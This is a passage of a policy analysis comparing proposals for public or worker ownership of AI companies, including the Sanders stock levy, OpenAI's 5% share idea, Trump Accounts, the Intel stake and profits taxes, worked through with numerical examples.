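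The bill bars the fund from rescuing failing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other public money. It would have a stronger reason to do so if millions of voters were receiving payments from the fund.

The levy would transfer about $7 trillion from existing shareholders. If American households own AI shares in the same proportions as other shares, the poorer half would bear about 1% of households' losses and could receive half of any payment divided equally, a very large transfer to people with little wealth. But pension savers and foreign investors would also lose. At June prices, Norway's oil fund would have lost about $31 billion on its Nvidia shares alone.

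### OpenAI's 5%

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could hold a diversified portfolio and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fund it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory", and the company offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who wanted to develop them.

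A more specific version emerged in July. Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to the public, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). He would have to persuade OpenAI's rivals, and Semafor had already reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about government stakes.

OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, so 5% of it would have been worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's estimate contributed 5%, the fund would start with $700 billion and could pay each person about $100 a year at the same rate.

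Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold them, according to Fortune (2026). The offer's reported terms include no protection against dilution of the public's stake and leave unclear whether the shares would carry voting rights.

A gift of this size could also be a good investment for the companies. If it led the government to adopt policies that raised OpenAI's value by a little over 5%, the existing shareholders would get back what they gave. Under Sanders's levy, the company's value would have to double for them to break even.

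### Trump Accounts or a sovereign fund

In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but they dropped the idea later that year because of concerns about the national debt. The idea returned in June 2026, when he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Semafor reported that Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had released no details by July.

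Trump Accounts are tax-advantaged investment accounts for American citizens under 18. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028, according to Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026). If the leading AI companies gave $700 billion of shares to roughly 73 million children, each child would get about $9,600.

Once children own the shares, a later Congress couldn't redirect them as easily as it could a fund's yearly payout. But adults who lose their jobs to AI would get nothing, and neither would children born after the transfer unless the companies gave more shares. Children could also sell their shares once they grew up, and those who did would have no claim on later profits. Lutnick's fund could include adults and future generations, although politicians would decide what it paid them.

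Private donors have begun to do some of what Bessent wanted. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Elon Musk will give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account. Musk had earlier promised one share to every American child. The new promise gives more per account, but children whose families haven't opened an account will get nothing. Bessent also said in November that an Anthropic founder would make a large donation to the accounts, but he didn't give the donor's name or the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

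Democrats other than Sanders are interested too. *Newsom calls for a national billionaires' tax* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Gavin Newsom, California's governor and a possible presidential candidate, has called for a "national public equity fund" with a major stake in the AI economy. Newsom did not specify the size of the stake.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that the previous administration had promised the company. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). That is a gain of about $36 billion, or roughly $105 per American, but nobody has received a payment from it.

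The Intel deal is a good precedent for government share ownership but a poor one for a levy. Intel agreed to it and received money, whereas Sanders's bill would take shares without payment. The government also bought when Intel was struggling and its shares were cheap. Rinehart points out that the high valuations of AI companies would make a similar purchase very expensive.

The administration has announced deals with more than two dozen companies, and its rights vary widely between them. At Intel, it has a right to returns but no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it has a "golden share", which lets it veto some decisions but gives it no claim on profits. Sanders wants both a right to returns and a say in company decisions.

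Wilkins and Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, think the main benefit of public ownership is civic, because shares could give citizens some say in how AI companies change workplaces and public debate. They say public ownership has limited the movement of jobs abroad at Volkswagen and Renault, in which European governments own shares. They also criticise Trump's deals because the public had almost no part in making them.

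Wilkins and Tucker make a reasonable case for shares with votes and public oversight, but it doesn't support the Intel deal very well, because a government that has promised to vote with the board can't give citizens much say. A veto over a few decisions, such as moving jobs abroad, might serve their purposes better than a large financial stake.

### A challenge in court

The Congressional Research Service says companies or shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. Their main arguments would be that it takes private property for public use without fair compensation, and that it imposes a "direct" tax without dividing it among the states by population. The Constitution requires that division for direct taxes, such as a tax on land, but it would be practically impossible for a levy on AI companies.

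Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, and excise taxes don't have to be apportioned among the states by population. Courts also rarely treat a tax as a taking of property. But this tax is based on a company's value rather than its sales or income, and the government would collect it in shares that carry board seats. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on some undistributed foreign profits but avoided deciding whether Congress can tax wealth.

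The shareholders' case looks serious, and the plan could fail if the government lost. If the government had to pay fair compensation for $7 trillion of shares, the public would gain nothing on the day of the transfer. Voluntary gifts of shares wouldn't raise this problem.

Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute makes a moral version of the objection, arguing that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on books, music, code and conversations that millions of people created.

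That reply gives the public a plausible claim on AI models, but it doesn't show that the public's share should be half. Many of those people live outside the United States and would receive nothing. The reply is also a weak justification for taking half of Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips. Half of Nvidia was worth about $2.4 trillion in June, a third of the fund's estimated value.

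### The cost of raising new money

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that the bill would slow innovation. A levy would do less damage than feared if companies were sure it would not be repeated, because it would take part of the value they had already created. The rule that every later share issue must include free shares for the fund is the more serious problem.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion after the levy, and the fund owns half of it. The company then sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth exactly what it costs.

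| Value of holdings, in billions of dollars | Before the sale | After an ordinary sale | After a sale under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Existing private shareholders | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| New investors | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole company | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The new investors won't pay more than their shares are worth, so the existing private shareholders bear the cost of the fund's free shares. These shareholders would break even only if a $1 billion data centre added $2 billion to the company's value. Anthropic raised about $105 billion from its IPO and private sale in November. Under this rule, raising that money would have moved more than $50 billion from its existing private shareholders to the fund.

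A company could avoid the problem by investing its own profits or by borrowing. The rule would therefore harm young companies that depend on outside investors more than established rivals with large profits, such as Nvidia. Heavier borrowing would also make companies more likely to fail, as it did with Fagor Electrodomésticos.

The $200 million threshold is also a problem for growing companies. A company with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. Some owners would probably sell the company or stop expanding it just before it reached the threshold.

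Slower investment may have some benefits. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier technology booms often led to excessive investment and then a crash, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But a rule that mainly penalises companies for raising money from shareholders is a poor way to do that. Congress could fix much of this by exempting shares sold for cash at a fair price, though the fund's percentage would then fall.

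### One commission on every board

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose four members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms and couldn't own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

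The commission would place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense. An ESOP trustee, by contrast, must put the financial interests of the plan's participants first. With half the votes, the commission could block many proposals at most companies but would usually need other shareholders' support to pass its own.

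American Action Forum objects that the same commission would have representatives on the boards of rival companies throughout the industry. American competition law generally forbids one person from being a director of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how rivals compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals.

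Norway's oil fund already owns shares in competing companies, but it isn't a close comparison because its stakes are far smaller and it doesn't appoint their directors.

The ban on coordination could also frustrate some of the bill's supporters. If the commission thought a new kind of model was dangerous, it might want every laboratory to delay releasing one, since a laboratory that delayed alone would lose customers to the others. But the bill seems to prohibit that kind of coordination, so Congress would probably have to order the delay through an ordinary safety law.

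### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

DeHaven argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) makes a similar argument from the left. Schneier and his co-author share Bernie Sanders’s aims but think that a government with a large stake in Nvidia would want the company to sell as many chips as possible, and so might weaken regulations, tolerate the mistreatment of workers or protect Nvidia from competitors. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public ownership because those billionaires expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up.

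Their main example is Norway, which they say is reluctant to act on climate change because it depends on oil companies. They attribute this dependence partly to its wealth fund's oil shares, but the fund owns no Norwegian companies, and Norway depends on its oil industry mostly through taxes and direct state stakes.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would prefer taxes to a public stake, such as a tax on data centres' energy use. A government that relies on an energy tax has a reason to want more data centres, just as one that owns shares has a reason to want higher profits. A tax reduces this conflict of interest mainly if it brings in less money than shares would, or if it leaves the government with no seat on the board.

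The other half of their plan avoids this problem by having governments build AI models to compete with private ones, as Swiss public institutions have done with Apertus. They concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance.

The Sanders bill has provisions meant to limit the conflict. Its commission would be separate from the agencies that regulate AI, would publish its votes at least quarterly and would not aim to maximize profit. But Congress would still decide both how to regulate the companies and how to spend the fund's money. Members who had promised voters $1,000 a year might hesitate to pass a safety law that cut the payment to $700.

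A government can also use its regulatory powers to obtain shares. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models while officials were considering public stakes in AI companies. Semafor suggested that the controls could become a step towards such a stake. There is no evidence that this was their purpose, but a company in that position might find it hard to refuse a request for a "voluntary" gift of shares.

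Elections would also change who controls any shares. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use stakes in private companies for their own goals as they look ahead to the 2028 election.

### What the polls asked

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June about a proposal to make AI companies give half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". In July 2026 news outlets reported from its results that 69% of Americans wanted this.

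Verasight told half of the respondents that the proposal came from "a Senator" and the other half that it came from Bernie Sanders.

| | "A Senator" | "Senator Bernie Sanders" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

The widely reported 69% support is therefore for the version without Sanders's name. With his name, support was 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even then, 48% of Republicans were in favour, according to Verasight (2026).

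The question included no arguments against the idea, didn't mention that the fund would vote on company decisions, and had no "don't know" option. When the same survey offered that option in a question about who should judge whether an AI model is safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many who "somewhat" supported the stock transfer may have been thinking about it for the first time.

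Support for sharing the gains in some form seems fairly solid. In a separate poll, JUST Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found a clear majority in favour of the principle. But people were less united when they could choose among policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports that the most popular of seven options was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone, selected by 39.9%. Free retraining for workers was just behind at 37.3%.

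## The same AI company under each form of ownership

The American plans and the older schemes behind them are hard to compare because they involve different companies, countries and sums of money. So suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, makes a profit of $40 billion a year and has 5,000 employees, in a country of 340 million residents. Its value per employee, $200 million, falls between the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

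If the company divided its whole profit equally among its employees, each would get $8 million a year. Dividing it among all residents instead would give each person $118 a year. A government that wanted to pay every resident $10,000 a year would need the entire profit of 85 such companies.

### What employees and customers could afford

To buy the company as a worker cooperative, the 5,000 members would each have to contribute $200 million. If each paid $20,000 to join, roughly what a new member pays at Mondragon, they would raise $100 million, or 0.01% of the price. If they borrowed the rest at 5% interest, they would owe about $50 billion a year in interest, which is more than the company earns.

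A cooperative that had owned the business from the start would have needed less money, because it would have had to raise only what the business spent, not its later market value. But Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed, which is still $28 million for each of 5,000 people.

If somebody gave the members the company, they would have the same reason to turn workers away as in Ward's model, but a much stronger one. A new member would have to add $8 million a year to profit, on top of her wages, or the other members' incomes would fall. The members would probably hire employees without votes instead.

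Customers could spread the cost more widely. If there were 100 million of them, each would need to supply $10,000, and the average customer would earn $400 a year in credits. But a business that bought 1% of the company's services would earn $400 million a year.

An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) would need to borrow $300 billion to buy 30% of the company. The law caps yearly contributions at $72,000 per employee, or $360 million for the whole staff, so repaying the loan would take 833 years, even if interest didn't count towards the cap. According to NCEO's *ESOP Tax Incentives and Contribution Limits*, some companies can use a second allowance on top of the usual limit of 25% of pay. That wouldn't help here, because the $72,000 cap is lower than 25% of pay for anyone earning more than $288,000.

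The trust could repay the loan faster using dividends on its shares, since they don't count towards these limits. If the company spent its whole profit on interest and dividends, and the trust put its part of the dividends towards the loan, the trust could repay it in about 30 years at 5% interest. The company would have nothing left for new chips during those years. Dividends must also be "reasonable", which should mean not much more than similar companies would pay, according to NCEO's *What are the limits for the deductibility of contributions to ESOPs*. Rival AI companies pay almost no dividends, so dividends this large might not qualify.

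### Income before and after half the jobs go

The table assumes that each group already has its stake and that the company then replaces half its staff with no change in profit. The figures for employees show their share of the year's profit, while those for residents show a payout of 5% of the stake's value, the rate in the Sanders bill.

| Form of ownership | Who receives it | Each person, with 5,000 staff | Each person, with 2,500 staff |
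|---|---|---|---|
| Worker cooperative | Members | $8 million | $16 million |
| ESOP with 30% | Employees in the plan | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 10% profit share | Employees | $800,000 | $1.6 million |
| 5% public stake | Residents | $7.35 | $7.35 |
| 50% public stake | Residents | $74 | $74 |

All three employee schemes reach half as many people after the cut and pay each of them twice as much. The 2,500 who leave get nothing more under the profit share, and only the balance of their member accounts from the cooperative. If the ESOP has repaid its loan and divided its shares equally, each leaver has a claim to $60 million. An unlisted company would have to find $150 billion, almost four years' profit, to buy those shares back.

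Residents keep their payments however few people the company employs, but they gain very little from the job cuts. If the 2,500 workers who lost their jobs had earned $400,000 each, the company would save $1 billion a year, and its profit would rise by 2.5%. If its value rose by a similar percentage, each resident's payment from the 5% stake would increase by 18 cents.

Most of the people whom this company's products replace would have worked for its customers, in call centres, insurance offices and software firms. Even a very generous employee scheme at the AI company would give them nothing, so only the public stakes in the table could benefit them.

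The fund's share of the company's current profit is also slightly too small to cover the public payouts. Its 5% stake, worth $50 billion, earns $2 billion of the $40 billion profit, but a 5% payout on the stake's value costs $2.5 billion. Unless the company grows, the fund has to sell shares to cover the difference, and more of them if the company reinvests its profit.

### A 5% stake through three rounds of new shares

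AI companies also often issue new shares to raise money and pay staff. Suppose the public fund owns 5% of the company, the company then issues 15% more shares three times, and its value rises only by the cash it raises.

| | Fund's stake without protection | Value if new shares sell at a fair price | Value if they sell at half price | Value if free shares keep the fund at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
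| At the start | 5% | $50.0 billion | $50.0 billion | $50.0 billion |
| After one round | 4.35% | $50.0 billion | $46.7 billion | $57.5 billion |
| After two rounds | 3.78% | $50.0 billion | $43.7 billion | $66.1 billion |
| After three rounds | 3.29% | $50.0 billion | $40.8 billion | $76.0 billion |

The last column assumes that the company raises as much cash as it would from sales at a fair price.

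After the company sells new shares three times at a fair price, the fund owns a third less of the company but has lost no money. If the company sells those shares at half that price, perhaps to friends of the founders, the fund loses $9.2 billion. A fund therefore needs protection against sales below the fair price more than it needs a fixed percentage of the company. If its shares carry votes, however, it loses influence with each sale, whatever the price.

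Free shares leave the fund $26 billion better off than ordinary sales would, and the other shareholders bear that cost. For a 5% stake, they lose about five cents for every dollar the company raises, compared with 50 cents under the Sanders bill. A five-cent loss would probably not stop many companies from raising money.

The fund could instead have a right to buy 5% of each new issue at the same price as other investors. It would keep its percentage at nobody else's expense, but it would have to spend $26 billion over the three rounds, more than ten years of payouts to residents. A cheaper compromise would be to give the fund free shares only when the company sells new ones below a fair price, though somebody would have to decide what price was fair for a private company.

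### A 20% tax compared with a 20% public share

When OpenAI's proposal for a government stake became public, critics pointed to simpler ways of sharing the money. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions a percentage of pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process.

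For the government, taking a percentage of the company's income is similar to owning shares in it. If the company pays out all of its $40 billion profit, a 20% profits tax gives the government $8 billion, and so does a 20% stake without votes. Both cost existing shareholders about the same. A company with 1,000 shares would give the government a 20% stake by issuing it 250 new ones, which would reduce the value of each old share by a fifth. Share prices would also fall by a fifth if investors expected a 20% tax to be permanent.

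For this reason, the economist Dean Baker has proposed replacing the corporate tax with shares. Companies would have to give the government a percentage of their shares equal to the target tax rate. The shares would be non-voting, but companies would otherwise treat the government like any other shareholder. If a company bought back 10% of its shares at $100 each, it would also buy 10% of the government's shares at that price.

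The two differ when profits and payments to shareholders move apart:

| What happens in a year | 20% profits tax | 20% non-voting share |
|---|---|---|
| The company earns $40 billion and pays it all out | $8 billion in cash | $8 billion in cash |
| It earns $40 billion and reinvests it all | $8 billion in cash | No cash, but a stake worth about $8 billion more |
| It loses $40 billion | No cash, and up to $8 billion less tax in later years | No cash, and a stake worth about $8 billion less |
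| It books $25 billion of its $40 billion profit in a tax haven | $3 billion in cash | A fifth of the whole $40 billion, when the company pays it out |
| Its value rises by $500 billion on hopes of future profit | Nothing yet | A gain of $100 billion on paper |

**Unrealised gains.** Shares have less of an advantage here than it appears from the last row, even for companies like Anthropic that become enormously valuable before they make a steady profit. If the hopes for such a company are justified, the tax will collect a fifth of its later profits, so the government's tax claim has become more valuable too. The practical difference is that the government can sell shares, or borrow against them, before the profits arrive.

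Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, warns that because AI companies seldom pay dividends, the government would have to keep selling shares until perhaps no revenue was left. This is too pessimistic if the shares rise in value. A fund that sells 5% of its shares every year has 36% of them left after 20 years, so the public owns a smaller percentage of the company. If the price rises by 6% a year after inflation, the remaining shares are worth 15% more than the original holding. If it rises by 2% a year, they are worth about half as much as the original holding.

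**Losses.** A shareholder automatically bears part of a loss, while a government that taxes profits often bears a smaller share of losses than it takes of profits. Suppose the company is considering a project with an even chance of making $60 billion or losing $40 billion, for an average gain of $10 billion. If the government taxed the profit at 20% and refunded 20% of any loss, the company would keep $8 billion on average. Without a refund it would keep $4 billion, so the tax would take 60% of the average gain.

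In practice, companies can usually set a loss against later profits. That helps a large company with other income but does nothing for one that fails. An ordinary profits tax is therefore likely to discourage risky new laboratories more than established ones. Non-voting shares avoid this problem.

**Profit shifting.** *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, points out that AI companies can shift profits by transferring software and other assets on paper to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Baker argues that if the government held shares in a company, managers could cheat the government only by cheating the other shareholders too.

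That is a good argument where the shareholders are in charge. But founders or large investors may also own a company that supplies the AI business. If they make the AI business overpay that supplier by $5 billion for data centres, a 20% public stake loses its claim to $1 billion of profit. A 20% tax on all companies in the country would still collect that $1 billion from the supplier. A broad tax therefore protects the public better than shares do when insiders move profit between their own companies, although shares are better protection against tax havens.

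**Repeal.** A legislature can cut a tax rate in an ordinary budget, and shareholders benefit at once. It would probably find giving back a public stake more embarrassing, because the stake has a visible price. But a government short of cash might sell a $200 billion stake to pay for one or two years of spending, and it could not sell a tax that way.

### The case for each

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates the normal return on an investment, which is the least that would persuade somebody to make it, from rent, which is any return above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rent doesn't, because the investment would have been made anyway.

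Suppose investors put $300 billion into the example company and required a return of 8% a year. Their normal return would be $24 billion, and the other $16 billion of profit would be rent. A 50% tax on the rent would raise $8 billion, as much as a 20% tax on the whole profit. A new project expected to earn exactly 8% would owe nothing under the rent tax and could still go ahead. Under the 20% tax, it would earn 6.4% after tax, and investors would turn it down.

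The government can come close to taxing only rent by letting companies deduct investments immediately but not interest. It then shares their costs as well as their income, much as Norway does with oil. Korinek and Lockwood warn that this works only if the government treats gains and losses alike, which is difficult. Rent is also hard to tell from luck, because a company that earns 30% may be the only survivor among ten that took the same risk.

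They see public shareholdings mainly as insurance against AI replacing workers, which would also reduce receipts from taxes on work, the source of most government revenue. This is a good reason to want a claim on AI profits, but not necessarily shares, because revenue from a profits tax would rise too. Shares would still help if the jobs disappeared several years before the profits arrived.

In their model, a one-off levy on existing capital does less harm than a permanent tax on normal returns, but only if nobody expects the levy. They still consider it impractical because investors would fear another one. Congress would debate Sanders's stock levy in public, so investors would almost certainly expect it.

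A tax also brings in cash without anyone having to value a private company. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the tax could fund AI regulators, and describes this revenue as steady. Revenue from a profits tax would not be very steady if AI companies kept swinging between profit and loss, but revenue from a tax on their sales might be.

The strongest argument for a tax is that it can cover every company. The United States has a corporate tax of 21%. If the example company paid it in full, $31.6 billion of profit would be left, and a 5% public stake would be entitled to $1.58 billion of that. Raising the tax rate to 25% would bring in about the same amount from this company. It would also bring in more tax from every bank, insurer and retailer that used AI to cut its wage bill.

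That comparison assumes that companies pay the full rate. According to CEPR, the think tank that publishes Baker's blog, avoidance pushes what they pay far below it. Baker therefore prefers to make the shares compulsory. His second choice is to let each company either pay the tax or give up shares, so that inspectors could concentrate on those that chose the tax. Under the voluntary version, a fast-growing AI laboratory with no profit to tax would have a strong incentive to keep its shares, and the public would miss the gains that shares capture best.

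Korinek and Lockwood put more weight on taxing consumption as the role of work declines. In their model, a permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. Owners of AI companies would therefore lose a fifth of what their wealth could buy without transferring any shares. But people who reinvest nearly all their gains would pay very little until they or their heirs spend the money.

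### Who would control the company

Suppose the company proposes to replace half its staff, and its ordinary shareholders would get to vote on the plan.

| Form | Votes | Could its holders block the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker cooperative | All of them, one per member | Yes, by majority |
| Customer cooperative | All of them, usually one per customer | Yes, though cheaper services might appeal to them more |
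| ESOP with 30% | 30%, often cast by a trustee | Only with allies, and a trustee must put the shares' value first |
| 10% profit share | None | Only by striking |
| 5% public stake with votes | 5% | Only if the vote was close |
| 50% public stake with votes | 50% | Yes, but it would need others to pass a plan of its own |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Only if the list included job cuts |
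| Non-voting public share | None | No |
| Profits tax | None | No |

Founders with special voting shares, like Anthropic's, could outvote the ESOP and the 5% stake. Lawmakers can regulate the company under any of these arrangements, so the public has some power over it even if the public's share carries no votes.

Avi-Yonah thinks control is the main reason for the government to take a stake, and would add a golden share to the stock levy because he considers AI a national security risk. He also sees a political danger that, if AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop a company it partly owned. The prospect of blame could make ministers more careful or give them a reason to play down problems.

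CEPR wants the public share to carry no votes. It argues that the Supreme Court has let the president choose who runs every federal agency except the central bank, so Donald Trump could use a voting stake to reward friends. The U.S. Senate bill tries to prevent this by letting the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If CEPR has read the court correctly, the court may strike down that protection.

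The government's power to collect the tax in shares could also depend on whether the shares carry votes. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the scholars who proposed the stock levy, cites a 1929 ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The ruling suggests that a tax need not be in cash. But it didn't involve giving the state a say in running a company, so it is a better precedent for non-voting shares than for the Sanders bill.

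A golden share limited to a few decisions, combined with a tax or a non-voting stake, would address much of Avi-Yonah's concern and part of CEPR's. The president's appointees could still misuse a veto, but they couldn't choose the company's managers or suppliers.

### People in other countries

The country's 340 million residents are about 4% of the world's population. A call-centre worker abroad could lose her job to this company's software and get nothing from its home country's fund.

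The Senate bill declares that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity, but it reserves the payments for people in the United States. Foreigners could even lose money. If they owned 20% of the example company, a 50% stock levy would cost them $100 billion.

Dividing the payout equally among everyone in the world would give each person about 30 cents a year from the 5% stake and $3 from the 50% stake. Giving part of it to fewer people would be more useful. A tenth of the payout from the 50% stake, or $2.5 billion, would cost each resident of the home country $7.35 a year and could pay $100 each to 25 million people abroad. The home country's voters might not agree to this, and foreigners would have no vote on whether it continued.

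Other governments can buy the company's shares, as Norway has done, if they have savings, and they can tax AI services where the customers live. *Position* recommends taxing tokens partly because profit taxes often miss multinational companies. Korinek and Lockwood think token taxes work well if they fall on households and exempt business use.

Suppose households in a country of 100 million people spend $10 billion a year on the company's services. A 10% tax would raise $1 billion, or $10 per resident, which is more than home-country residents get from the 5% stake. But if the company raised its prices enough to recover half the tax, local customers would pay $500 million of it, and the country would gain only about $5 per person from the company.

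A country that depends on foreign AI would struggle to win back much ownership through taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models taxes on AI, robots and wealth, together with a public fund and a policy of keeping data centres at home, and finds that foreigners still own about half the stock. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but it is a useful warning for countries with no large AI companies.

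A company that signed the Windfall Clause could name beneficiaries in any country, and the charitable gifts that AI companies' founders have promised could also go anywhere. Both are voluntary, however, and a foreign government has little power to compel a company or its owners to take part.

### Combining employee shares with a public fund

Employees and residents can each have a stake in the same company. Suppose employees hold 5% of the example company's shares, with voting rights, and a public fund holds 20%, without voting rights. Private investors keep the other 75%. If the company pays out all its profit, each employee gets $400,000 a year and each resident gets $24.

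Employees would then have a voice inside the company, and the public's income wouldn't depend on how many people worked there. But the employees' 5% would still go to fewer and fewer people as the company automated. One solution would be to cap each employee's part at $400,000 and pass the rest of the pool to the public fund:

| Number of staff | Each employee without a cap | Each employee with a cap | Extra for each resident with a cap |
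|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | 0 |
| 2,500 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $2.94 |
| 500 | $4 million | $400,000 | $5.29 |

The cap would also remove one reason for employees to oppose hiring. At 2,500 staff, a new colleague's share would come from money that had been going to the public, so no other employee would receive less. The fund would need a legal right to the surplus, because the remaining employees would gain a lot from abolishing the cap.

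Protecting the public fund from dilution can make it harder to give employees shares. Under the Senate bill, a company that gave its employees $1 billion of shares would have to give the fund another $1 billion. A combined scheme could exempt employee shares up to a fixed limit, such as 1% of the company each year.

A government could also tax AI profits and put the money into a fund that buys shares in many companies. The public would then depend less on one company's success. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* treats the tax and the fund as complements, but finds that paying the revenue straight to households reduces inequality most, while saving it builds a public stake but does less for inequality in the near term.

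A 20% tax on the example company would raise $8 billion a year, enough to pay each resident $24 a year immediately. If the government instead saved that money in a fund each year for 20 years and earned 5% a year after inflation, the fund would reach about $265 billion. It could then pay each resident $39 a year indefinitely, on top of the $24 from the tax. But someone who lost her job in the second year would wait another 18 years for her first payment.
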